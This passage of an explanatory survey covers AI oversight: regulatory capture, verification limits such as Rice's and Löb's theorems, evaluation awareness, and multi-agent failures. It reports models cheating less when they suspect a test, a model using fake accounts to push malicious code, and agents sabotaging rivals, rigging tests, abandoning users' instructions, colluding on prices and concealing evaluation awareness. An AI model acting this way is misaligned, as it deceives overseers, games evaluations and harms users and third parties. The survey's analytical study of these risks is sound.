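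An independent overseer is of limited use if it is unwilling to act. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse, used many of them, and expressed concern for years. It never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose giving AI supervisors the power to stop a short, published list of actions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability, and having them also record decisions not to intervene. They concede that a company facing a stop could withdraw from the contract or move its work abroad, so a lasting arrangement would need legislation.

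### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark accept that companies will choose and pay their overseers, and try to make that safe. Under their proposal, a government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators. Every AI company, including Anthropic, where Clark works, must buy one regulator's services and may switch to another. The regulators compete on cost and convenience, but in theory not on leniency, since a regulator that fails to achieve those outcomes loses its licence. For example, a government might license firms that test whether AI models could help terrorists make biological weapons, and an expert group would judge whether each firm's tests justified high confidence.

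An obvious objection to private regulators is that they could fail as the credit-rating agencies did. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that private regulators might help their clients cheat. They reply that a government would have to watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies, and that rival regulators would have a motive to expose each other. They also admit that the system needs enough AI companies to support competition among regulators, and a government willing to revoke licences.

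The proposal works best where outcomes are frequent and visible, as with accidents involving self-driving cars. It is harder to apply to rare disasters. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1 per cent a year under a strict regulator and 1 per cent under a lax one. The lax regulator would still have a clean record after ten years about 90 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), so the government could not rely on that record and would have to test the regulator's methods directly.

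How the government pays regulators also matters. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares two schemes in a model where companies see how much a regulator invests in detection before deciding whether to be safe. A bounty scheme pays regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour. A vigilant scheme pays them unless the government discovers that they missed something they should have caught.

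A simplified version shows why the bounty backfires. Suppose good detection costs a regulator 1, poor detection costs nothing and catches nothing, and the government pays 2. Companies behave safely only if detection is good.

| Scheme | Regulator's profit with good detection | Regulator's profit with poor detection |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant, if the government always finds what the regulator missed | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0 |
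| Vigilant, if it finds it with probability q | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2(1 − q) |

Good detection deters companies from breaking the rules, which leaves the regulator with no bounties to collect. The vigilant scheme rewards good detection, but only if the government finds more than half of the regulator's failures (1 > 2(1 − q)). Bova and colleagues likewise conclude that governments would need a strong capacity of their own to monitor AI companies. Their model matches companies with regulators, so it does not test what happens when companies seek out a lenient one.

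### A record that no party controls

All of these remedies keep a single overseer and try to protect its independence. Another approach is to let every party check the others. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) tested this in the last of four studies of a simulated town, where AI agents talk, work and vote, and can steal, punch, intimidate and burn down buildings.

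Ten agents were divided among three organisations, A, B and C. In half of the runs, C hosted the whole platform, ran the guard that blocked offences, kept the only log, and judged every complaint. In the other half, each organisation kept its own copy of a shared record of signed actions. An agent's action took effect only if the two organisations other than the agent's own accepted it, and a complaint against an agent succeeded only if those two both found the offence in their copies.

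The experimenters then scripted C to cheat in half of the runs of each type. It let its own agents' offences through, deleted them from the log it kept, and had its agents file a false complaint against A or B every four hours of simulated time. Each condition had five runs:

| Platform | Conduct of C | Offences by C's agents | False complaints upheld | Attempted offences blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
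| Central host | Honest | 0 | None filed | 69 |
| Central host | Cheating | 71 | 55 of 55 | 6 |
| Shared record | Honest | 0 | None filed | 88 |
| Shared record | Cheating | 0 | 0 of 55 | 129 |

Under the cheating host, agents also filed 42 genuine complaints against C's side, and the host upheld none. With the shared record, no offences or false convictions occurred in ten runs, although C tried to cheat in only five of those.

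The cheating host is the extreme case of capture, in which the overseer belongs to one of the parties it oversees. The figures are less informative than they look because they follow almost entirely from the rules. A host coded to ignore its own side's offences will ignore them, and C could not cheat the shared record because, under the rules, it never judged its own agents. Hyland-Wood and colleagues say they expected these outcomes from the design.

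The agents' reactions were not scripted. A and B's agents filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, and retaliated no more than under an honest host. Hyland-Wood and colleagues had predicted that these agents would stop complaining once complaints proved useless, or would retaliate. Members of C's own side filed 15 of the 42 complaints and were the victims of 39 of the 71 offences. Nobody proposed expelling any of C's agents. If real agents behave like this, people can't count on them to notice or remove a captured overseer.

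That condition is very uncertain. All the agents used one model, Grok, and the runs lasted two simulated days. A single agent, instructed to create conflict, committed all 71 offences. Two of the three authors designed the protocol behind the shared record, and all three designed its rule system, though they registered their predictions in advance and published their code and data. No agent in the simulation could attack the protocol itself.

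The study did not test one weakness of the voting rule. A conviction needs the vote of every organisation except the accused's, so a single captured organisation can prevent a correct conviction as easily as a single honest one can prevent a false conviction. If C had been paying B, B could have prevented every conviction of C's agents, although A could still have blocked their offences beforehand.

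A shared record also works only for rules that a computer can apply without judgement. It can block a forbidden action, but Hyland-Wood and colleagues note that agents could still use permitted messages to mislead one another or conspire against a third party. In the hospital's market, the record could stop a supplier from deleting a bad delivery, but someone would still have to decide whether the gloves were good enough.

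## When does self-reference defeat a check on alignment?

Besides a record of what its purchasing agent has done, the hospital might want a program that reads the agent's code before deployment and certifies that the agent will never break a rule. Self-reference places logical limits on this kind of check because no program can correctly judge all programs, including ones that contain a copy of the checker. It also causes a practical problem for tests, because an AI system may detect a test and change its behaviour. The logical limits are certain but apply to fewer cases than they may seem to. The practical problem varies in degree and appears to be growing.

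### No program can judge every program

The logical limits start from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever finish on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose a program H could. Somebody could then write a program D that takes the text of any program p and uses H to predict whether p would finish if it received its own text as input. If H predicts that p would finish, D runs forever. Otherwise D stops. When D receives its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts, which contradicts the assumption that H is always correct.

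A program that could always tell safe agents from unsafe ones would also solve the halting problem. Take the rule that the agent must never spend more than $10,000 without approval:

1. Suppose a program V could read the code of any agent and decide correctly whether it would ever break the rule.
2. Take any program M and input i, and write an agent A that first runs M on i, placing no orders meanwhile. If that run finishes, A buys $50,000 of gloves without approval.
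3. If M finishes on i, A breaks the rule. If M runs forever, A never reaches the purchase, so it never breaks the rule.
4. V's verdict on A therefore reveals whether M finishes on i. No program can work that out in every case, so V can't exist.

Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to every property of programs' behaviour that some programs have and others lack. A program that runs forever without producing any output either has the property or lacks it. The proof still works if A imitates a program of the opposite kind once M has finished.

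*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) gives a version in which the self-reference is easier to see. It describes a hypothetical model that contains a copy of the verifier and can reproduce its own code. The model runs the verifier on itself, then gives a bad output if the verdict is "aligned" and a good one if the verdict is "misaligned".

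Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that is right about every agent, but not one that approves only the agents it can prove safe and rejects the rest. Such a verifier would reject some safe agents, but a hospital whose agent was rejected could buy a different one. The theorem also doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as its length.

### A stronger claim about general AI

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that the obstruction returns whenever someone tries to avoid it. For example, someone might consider only finite machines, since real computers have limited memory. A verifier can then check any one machine in principle, though the check may take far too long. But Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can list all the statements that are true of every finite structure,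 so a verifier still can't produce one certificate that covers every machine a system might turn itself into.

The argument centres on self-modification. Suppose a harmless agent's only update rule is to replace itself tomorrow with the agent A from the proof above. It is safe today, but predicting whether it will be safe tomorrow means solving the halting problem for M and i. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can always predict from a system's certified safety whether the next update will preserve that safety.

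According to the paper, a more capable supervisor doesn't help, because anything able to audit a general AI system must itself be general and so needs its own supervisor. (A supervisor similar to the system, as when an AI grades a similar AI in training, may also share its flaws.) The paper concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate, and that no such system is truly general.

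The theorems concern procedures that must work for every possible system and update, but a hospital installs one update at a time and can refuse any that nobody has verified. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that a verifier can certify one fixed system at one moment, and treats restrictions on updates as a sacrifice of generality. That sacrifice can be small. An agent that may rewrite everything except a fixed payment gate, which blocks unapproved spending above the limit, could keep learning for years without breaking the spending rule. The only generality it would lose is the ability to remove the gate, which the hospital wouldn't want it to have.

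### Systems that people can check

Melo and colleagues draw a more practical conclusion from Rice's theorem. Since nobody can verify an arbitrary system, they propose building systems from parts already proven to have the desired property, using only operations that preserve it. This yields an infinite family of systems, each guaranteed to have the property.

Melo and colleagues begin with an ordinary neural network, which always finishes because it performs a fixed number of calculations. If its input has L bits, a verifier could in principle try all 2ᴸ inputs. This is infeasible in practice, because even a 40-character message has 320 bits and so about 10⁹⁶ possible values. They therefore prefer a filter, in which a separate judge program examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one it accepts, such as "place no order". The combined system then never gives an output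 that the judge would reject, whatever the network has learned.

The guarantee can disappear when the network runs in a loop, as it does in an agent, because the loop may never finish and the judge assessed only single outputs. Melo and colleagues restore halting with a counter that forces the agent to stop after a set number of steps. But halting only makes it possible in principle to decide whether the agent is safe. A judge that rejects any unapproved order above $10,000 would still accept two orders of $6,000 for the same gloves. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty. An agent that exploits a badly defined judge is a case of adversarial Goodhart.

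The theorem still allows substantial proofs about ordinary software. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The work took about 20 person-years, and the proof assumes that the hardware works correctly.

Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the researchers needed a proof for only one program, not a method that works for every program. They could also change the code when a proof failed.

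Machine-checked proofs also weaken the argument about supervisors. Finding a proof may take great ability, but a simple program that never changes can check it. An engineer can therefore accept a proof from an AI system without trusting the system. However, the engineer needs an exact statement of the property to be proved, which is available for "no memory errors" but not for "buys what the hospital would want".

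### Löb's theorem

An agent that accepts only proofs faces another difficulty when it has to decide whether to trust a system that reasons as it does, because there are limits to what a mathematical theory can prove about itself. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent theory that contains basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer can list, leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Gumbau Mezquita points out that an agent might therefore be safe even though no proof of its safety exists in the chosen theory. Gödel's second theorem shows that theories like Peano arithmetic also cannot prove the standard formula expressing their own consistency.

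Martin Löb later proved a more general result. Write T for the theory, φ for any statement, and □φ for "T proves φ". Löb's theorem holds that if T proves □φ → φ, meaning "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T proves φ outright. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, gives a derivation in 12 lines, which shortens to this:

1. Assume that T proves □φ → φ.
2. Construct a sentence ψ that means "if T proves this sentence, then φ". In symbols, T proves that ψ is equivalent to □ψ → φ.
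3. Suppose T proves ψ. Then T also proves □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to it. T proves □ψ too, because it can verify its own proofs step by step. From these two results T proves φ. T can carry out this whole argument itself, so T proves □ψ → □φ.
4. Combining this with step 1, T proves □ψ → φ.
5. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ.
6. T therefore proves □ψ, and by step 4 it proves φ.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when φ is the false statement 0 = 1. If a theory proved its own consistency, it would prove that 0 = 1 is not provable, and hence that □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem it would then prove 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent.

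### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose the purchasing agent places an order only when it can prove in T that the order is safe. It wants to hand its work over to a faster successor that follows the same policy. To approve the successor on those grounds, it has to prove in T that, for every order a,

□safe(a) → safe(a).

Now let b be a reckless order that spends the year's budget in a day. The general approval covers b, so T proves □safe(b) → safe(b). By Löb's theorem, T then proves safe(b). The same reasoning works for every other order, so a theory that proved the general approval would prove every order safe. Since b is not safe, T cannot prove the general approval if everything T proves is true. The agent can approve only orders it has already proved safe itself, which leaves little point in having a faster successor.

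This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, arises even if the successor is an exact copy of the agent and T contains no errors. An agent could approve the successor by reasoning in a stronger theory that includes the assumption that T is right. But the successor, reasoning only in T, would then need a weaker theory for its own successor, and the theory would keep getting weaker with each generation.

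The obstacle blocks only a certain kind of proof. An engineer might approve the successor because its first thousand orders were good, or because the two programs share tested code. An agent could use the same evidence if its designers let it act on high confidence instead of proof, though it would occasionally make a mistake.

### Logics that avoid the obstacle

Löb's theorem also causes trouble in formal models of knowledge and belief. Ahrenbach identifies four conditions that produce it:

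- the agent can consider self-referential sentences;
- it knows the consequences of what it knows;
- when it knows something, it knows that it knows it;
- it knows every theorem of the logic.

The most popular logic of knowledge, S5, satisfies the last three and also assumes that whatever an agent knows is true. If the agent can consider self-referential sentences, S5 implies that the agent knows every statement, including false ones. Ahrenbach calls this a crash and finds that three other well-known logics crash too.

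Ahrenbach proposes two logics that avoid the crash by relaxing axioms rather than forbidding self-referential sentences, which game theorists need to define common knowledge, as in "everybody knows this sentence". Only the third condition varies among normal modal logics, the family usually used for this purpose, so it is a natural candidate for weakening. Without it, an agent might know something without knowing that it knows it.

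This is a good repair for a model of human knowledge, but it doesn't remove the successor problem for agents that act on proofs. If T contains arithmetic and □ has its ordinary meaning, the third condition is a theorem about T, so a designer can't leave it out.

Löb's theorem also has uses. Ahrenbach cites research showing that agents whose reasoning obeys the theorem can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray.

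### Can a theory verify its own consistency?

Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, accepts Gödel's theorems but rejects the common conclusion that no theory can establish its own consistency. Gödel's formula for the consistency of Peano arithmetic states that no x is the code of a proof of 0 = 1. Peano arithmetic can't restrict x to ordinary whole numbers, because its axioms also hold in unintended models with extra, infinite "numbers". Those numbers don't correspond to any proof somebody could write down, so Artemov considers the formula stronger than real consistency.

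Artemov replaces the single formula stating that Peano arithmetic is consistent with an endless list of statements: 0 is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1, 1 is not the code of such a proof, and so on. He proves them all with a selector proof, in which a program writes a proof of any given statement on the list, and one finite proof in Peano arithmetic shows that the program always succeeds.

The program works because any proof is finite, so its formulas have some maximum complexity. Peano arithmetic can't define truth for all its formulas at once, but it can define truth up to any fixed level of complexity. The program uses the definition for the level that proof needs to show that the axioms in the proof are true, that each step preserves truth, and that 0 = 1 is not true. The proof therefore can't end in 0 = 1. More complex proofs require more of the axioms, so no finite set of axioms covers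 the whole list. The selector proof therefore doesn't yield Gödel's single formula, and it doesn't contradict his theorem.

One objection is that a trivial program would also pass the formal test. It could check whether the given number is the code of a proof of 0 = 1. If it isn't, the calculation proves that it isn't. If it is, the theory is inconsistent and therefore proves every statement, including the desired one. Peano arithmetic can prove that this trick always works, but it provides no evidence of consistency. Artemov raises this case and requires an ordinary, meaningful mathematical argument as well as the formal one. That is reasonable, but someone then has to judge whether the argument is meaningful, which can't be settled within the formal theory.

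Artemov concludes that a supposed logical barrier to self-verifying AI is gone, but this helps the purchasing agent only to a limited extent. A selector proof can establish that T proves, for each order and each proof the successor might offer, "if this is a proof that the order is safe, then the order is safe". The agent could therefore check the successor's proofs as they arrive. But to give general approval in advance, the agent must move from "T proves each of these statements" to "all of them are true", which it can do only if it already trusts T. Peano arithmetic also can't give a selector proof of consistency for the theory formed by adding Gödel's consistency formula to Peano arithmetic's axioms, or for any stronger theory, so the method wouldn't cover a successor that uses one of these theories.

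Consistency is also a much weaker property than alignment. An agent that assumes the wards need no gloves could reason from that premise forever without contradicting itself.

### How often do models suspect a test?

The program D in Turing's proof needs an exact copy of the checker, but a language model can undermine a test just by guessing that it is being tested. An AI system's ability to recognise when it is being tested is called evaluation awareness.

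The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before release, examines whether those models would undermine safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe a test in which the model works as a research assistant in a simulated AI company and has opportunities for sabotage. They also measure how often models try to distinguish evaluation from deployment, and how well they can.

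The latest figures are high, but they measure different things:

| Source of figure | Model | What counts as awareness | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Claude Mythos 5.2, before release | The model considers that it might be in an alignment evaluation | 96% of cases |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal signs that the model treats the situation as a test and lets this affect a real choice | 43% of audit transcripts |
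| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 | The same | 36%, 35% and 32% |

The 96 per cent figure comes from UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and a model that suspects a test in every task can't tell tests from real work. If Mythos 5.2 had the same suspicion in 90 per cent of real tasks, its suspicion would be almost no evidence of whether a test was under way. Evaluators therefore need to know how often the model suspects a test during real tasks as well as during tests.

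cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, explains how Anthropic obtained its figures. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal signs connect to a concrete choice. This can detect awareness that the model never writes down, but it depends on the tools and the judge being accurate.

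Unwritten evaluation awareness also matters for monitoring, because monitors often read an agent's written reasoning as well as its actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Apollo Research (2026) warns that more capable models will probably be better at concealing evaluation awareness, so it may become harder to detect as it becomes more important.

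### What awareness does to test results

A model's awareness that it is being evaluated does no harm if the model behaves the same way regardless. cheema calls this consistency evaluation invariance and complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour.

In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Each model did the task with and without a line at the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days and used one cue, and peralice calls it very tentative.

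Even a partial effect of this kind can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a model cheats 7 per cent of the time when it recognises a test and 34 per cent of the time otherwise. If it recognises nine tests in ten, evaluators will measure a rate of 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 34 = 9.7 per cent. Another model that cheats 10 per cent of the time, whether or not it recognises a test, would look slightly worse but cheat less than a third as often in real use.

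Awareness of being tested doesn't always make models look better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models' choices in safety tests with similar choices in production. In the tests, an agent working on a long task met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests than in production, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a mistaken belief about the test's purpose.

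Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Saying only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective shifted the results substantially, and naming an incorrect one shifted them substantially in the opposite direction. A model might, for example, assume that a test measures persistence and continue despite a warning that it would have respected in real use.

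This doesn't necessarily conflict with peralice's result, because the models differed and peralice's line also gave a clue to the objective by mentioning agent behaviour. If Hsu and Arnesen are right, what a model thinks the evaluators want matters more than whether it suspects a test, and evaluators can't correct for awareness by assuming that every model behaves worse after release.

Models can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at UK AISI, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid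 grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

A model's belief that "this is only a test" may therefore be as much an excuse for bad behaviour as a cause of it. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right when the model attacks people who might be real, because wrongly assuming they are simulated would do so much harm.

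Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because a model may behave well only when it suspects a test. In earlier tests, UK AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it couldn't rule out that awareness of the evaluation had affected the result. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and UK AISI both found newer models less aggressive than Mythos 5, but disagree about whether better training or evaluation awareness explains the improvement. More realistic tests could help settle this, because the effects of better training should persist when a model has no reason to suspect a test.

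The most realistic way to test an agent is to audit its real work. If the hospital's auditor picks a tenth of all orders at random after delivery, the agent can't know in advance which orders to make look good. An agent that breaks the rules in 20 orders would have about a 12 per cent chance (0.9²⁰) of escaping detection. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which the company monitors models during training and deployment as well as running fixed tests. But a later audit can't undo irreparable harm, so developers still need to test before release for actions that could cause it.

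### A paradox without self-reference

The name "AI alignment paradox" suggests another of these problems. *The AI Alignment Paradox* (West and Aydin, 2024) claims that the better developers align a model with their values, the easier they may make it for an adversary to give it opposing ones. Training a model to behave well also teaches it to distinguish good behaviour from bad. If the model represents that distinction clearly and separately from its other knowledge, an adversary may be able to reverse the distinction without damaging the model's other abilities. Similarly, an accurate list of defective gloves that helps a hospital avoid them could also help a dishonest trader find them.

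The claim is a paradox only in that it is surprising. No check applies to itself, and the model doesn't have to reason about a check or even know that one exists. Instead, an outside adversary exploits something that training put in the model. The distortion caused by evaluation awareness would disappear if the model had no beliefs about tests, but the adversary could reverse the model's values whatever the model believed about tests. More realistic tests would therefore not prevent the attack.

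West and Aydin illustrate their argument with examples but don't measure how vulnerability changes as alignment improves. They cite earlier theoretical and experimental work that supports part of the argument. Still, a model with a clearer sense of harm may also be better at recognising and refusing attempts to manipulate it through its instructions. That wouldn't help against an adversary who can alter the model's internal state directly or who rewrites its answers afterwards. The net effect of better alignment probably depends on what the adversary can access, and developers can limit access to a model's internals more easily than they can control what happens to its answers.

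## What can fail in a group of agents that does not fail in one?

A market could fail even if every agent in it passes its own tests. If the hospital's auditor checks a random tenth of all orders, the hospital can learn whether its purchasing agent follows the rules. But the audit wouldn't show that the suppliers' agents have settled on a high price for gloves, or that forty other hospitals use copies of the same agent and will all order on the same morning.

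### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, contains the most widely used scheme for classifying failures specific to groups of agents. The scheme sorts these failures by whether the agents have the same goal and whether people want the agents to cooperate.

| | People want cooperation | People do not want cooperation |
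|---|---|---|
| Agents share a goal | Miscoordination: a hospital's two agents both reorder the same gloves | Collusion: an AI auditor and an AI buyer both want a clean monthly report |
| Goals partly conflict | Conflict: two rival hospitals bid up the last masks until both overpay | Collusion: suppliers' agents keep glove prices high |

Agents share a goal, as the term is used here, if they rank every outcome in the same order. Two agents that each want the last box of masks for their own hospital have similar goals, but they don't share one. Conflict includes open fighting and any other outcome that the agents could have improved for one of them without making another worse off. If their goals are completely opposed, no such improvement exists, so there is no failure to cooperate.

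To show miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an ambulance, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Either rule would have worked if both drivers had followed it, but the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

Their main example of collusion is from Germany, where many petrol stations adopted price-setting algorithms from 2017. Margins rose by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors and by 9 per cent across all markets with competition. Better forecasts of demand might explain part of the increase, but the larger rise in markets with two competitors suggests that the algorithms had learned not to undercut each other.

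Whether cooperation among agents is a failure depends on whose wishes count. If AI agents buying for several hospitals agree on a maximum price for gloves, the hospitals may consider it joint purchasing, while the suppliers may consider it a cartel. An analyst therefore has to specify whose reliance on the agents is at stake before classifying the cooperation as a failure.

### Seven risk factors

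Miscoordination, conflict and collusion describe what went wrong. Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors separately, as mechanisms that can produce these failures:

| Risk factor | How it can lead to failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | An agent knows something that another needs but cannot verify | A supplier truthfully describes its gloves as sound, but the buyer can't check and walks away |
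| Network effects | Small changes spread or grow as agents pass things on | One agent summarises a recall notice, another summarises the summary, and the batch number disappears |
| Selection pressures | Training or customers favour agents with harmful habits | A supplier keeps whichever sales agent wins most orders, even if it wins them by bluffing |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to one another in a loop | Fast trading algorithms contributed to the 2010 flash crash, though later research concluded that they did not cause it |
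| Commitment and trust | Agents that can't bind themselves miss good deals, while agents that can may make binding threats | The Soviet "Dead Hand" system would have launched nuclear missiles if the country's leaders were incapacitated |
| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that no member has | Moderation bots that each remove unpopular posts might together shift users' political views |
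| Multi-agent security | Groups create new ways to attack and new weaknesses | A malicious instruction passes from one agent to the next |

Hammond and colleagues say that the factors are not exhaustive and can overlap. For example, a conflict might begin because each side has private information, escalate through a feedback loop, and continue because neither side can make a credible promise. Emergent agency is the only factor without a case study, because in 2025 Hammond and colleagues knew of no example among advanced AI agents.

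### Do conflict and collusion follow from incentives?

*Institutional AI* argues that the three failure modes need different remedies. Agents that miscoordinate fail to achieve their own goals, so shared conventions and better error handling should help them. Agents that fight or collude, however, may be achieving theirs. Better communication wouldn't stop the suppliers' agents from fixing prices and might make it easier.

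The paper therefore proposes institutions that change the agents' payoffs. If an agent gains Δu by breaking a rule, a sanction S larger than Δu makes the violation unprofitable. Suppose a supplier's agent earns an extra $2,000 a month by fixing prices. A fine of $2,500 a month would be enough if a monitor caught every violation. If the monitor caught one in four, the fine would have to exceed $8,000, because 0.25 × $8,000 = $2,000.

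Collusion may be hard to catch even when every price is public. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a game in which three to eight agents bought goods at the same wholesale price and resold them, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they started colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still colluded, using a public list to match each other's prices to the penny.

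A monitor could find the agreement in the private messages, but the second version of the game had no messages. Matching prices don't prove collusion, because identical sellers in fierce competition would also charge the same price, close to cost. A regulator would need to know the sellers' costs before deciding whom to fine.

Conflict fits the argument less well. In another experiment, which lasted four hours, Anthropic gave three copies of a model access to the same software and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. They disabled one another's accounts, repeatedly shut down one another's programs, and disguised their own code as a rival's.

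Each model played out this situation 120 times. Most runs with the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98 per cent of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. The tasks were equally incompatible for every model, so incentives alone can't explain the difference. Anthropic suspects the difference depends partly on whether a model considers what the other agents are trying to do. In the successful runs, the agents realised that the others were following conflicting instructions and were not hostile.

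A truce wasn't always a good result for the people who had set the tasks. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losers then abandoned their users' instructions. No user had agreed to the contest. Under Hammond and colleagues' scheme, this comes close to collusion, because the agents escaped a conflict by cooperating in a way their users might not have wanted. Other agents removed their malicious code and asked a human to decide, which kept the choice with the people entitled to make it. Mythos-class models also often locked the other agents out before negotiating with them.

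Training that reduces one failure may increase another. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a simulated vending business in which Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic attributed this to business training and to training that taught Claude to resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. Conversely, Anderson warns that agents trained mainly as helpers in a team may drop their own task too readily when the group proposes another.

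### Agents with the same goal

Miscoordination can also be harder to fix than *Institutional AI* suggests. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Some groups organised themselves, some had prescribed teams, and some took orders from an agent appointed as chief executive. All the games were bad, and how the agents were organised made little difference.

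The choice of model mattered more. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 876 and 980 changes to the code but completed few of them, often because the changes clashed. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most clashes by hardly touching one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files extensively and still got most of their changes accepted.

A more controlled experiment used "hidden profile" tasks, which psychologists developed to study human groups. In such a task, four agents might have to choose between two glove suppliers. All four know facts that favour the worse supplier, but each agent alone knows some of the facts that show the other is better. The group can choose well only if its members share what they alone know and the others take it seriously.

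Anthropic ran 400 such discussions per model, on decisions such as hiring and investment, and counted how often most of the group voted for the better option. Mythos 5 groups did so about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of other models between 17 and 36 per cent. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time. Four agents voting by coin toss would produce a majority for the better option 31 per cent of the time, if a tie counts as failure, so groups of some models did worse after discussion than they would have by guessing.

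It might help to require every agent to list the facts that only it knows before anyone states a preference. Telling agents always to believe a lone dissenter would also improve their results in the hidden profile task, but it would worsen them in a related experiment, where a listener had to make decisions from the reports of four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. When that rate was higher, Mythos 5 still chose routes with near 85 per cent accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. Anthropic notes that people balance trust and doubt partly through institutions such as reputation and courts, which agents mostly lack.

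### Why safety may not carry over to the group

*Institutional AI* claims that a collective of safe agents is not safe by default. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) gives a mathematical example for corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. It starts from an earlier model in which a single agent may act at once, wait for a human's decision, or switch itself off. The agent is unsure how much its action is worth to the human, who knows the value but sometimes chooses badly. The agent counts as corrigible if it expects waiting to be at least as good as either alternative.

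Suppose the agent's belief about the value of its action follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a larger β means a more error-prone human. The agent is then corrigible exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β.

When σ and β both equal 1, it waits if μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. Above 0.5, it is so confident in the action that it expects to lose more from the human's mistakes than to gain from the human's knowledge.

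In the published version of their paper, Agrawal and colleagues consider two agents that each control an advertising campaign under one manager. This example replaces an earlier one about two nations whose AI systems detect the same cyber threat. Each advertising agent rates its own campaign as probably good (μ = 0.48) and the other's as probably bad (μ = −0.48). If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget between them, so their joint value is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are what each would be worth alone.

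The table gives the payoff that each agent expects, with the first agent's payoff first:

| What the agents do | Two nations | Two campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 6, 6 | 0.39, 0.40 |
| First acts, second waits | 4, 2 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| First waits, second acts | 2, 4 | −0.18, 0.39 |
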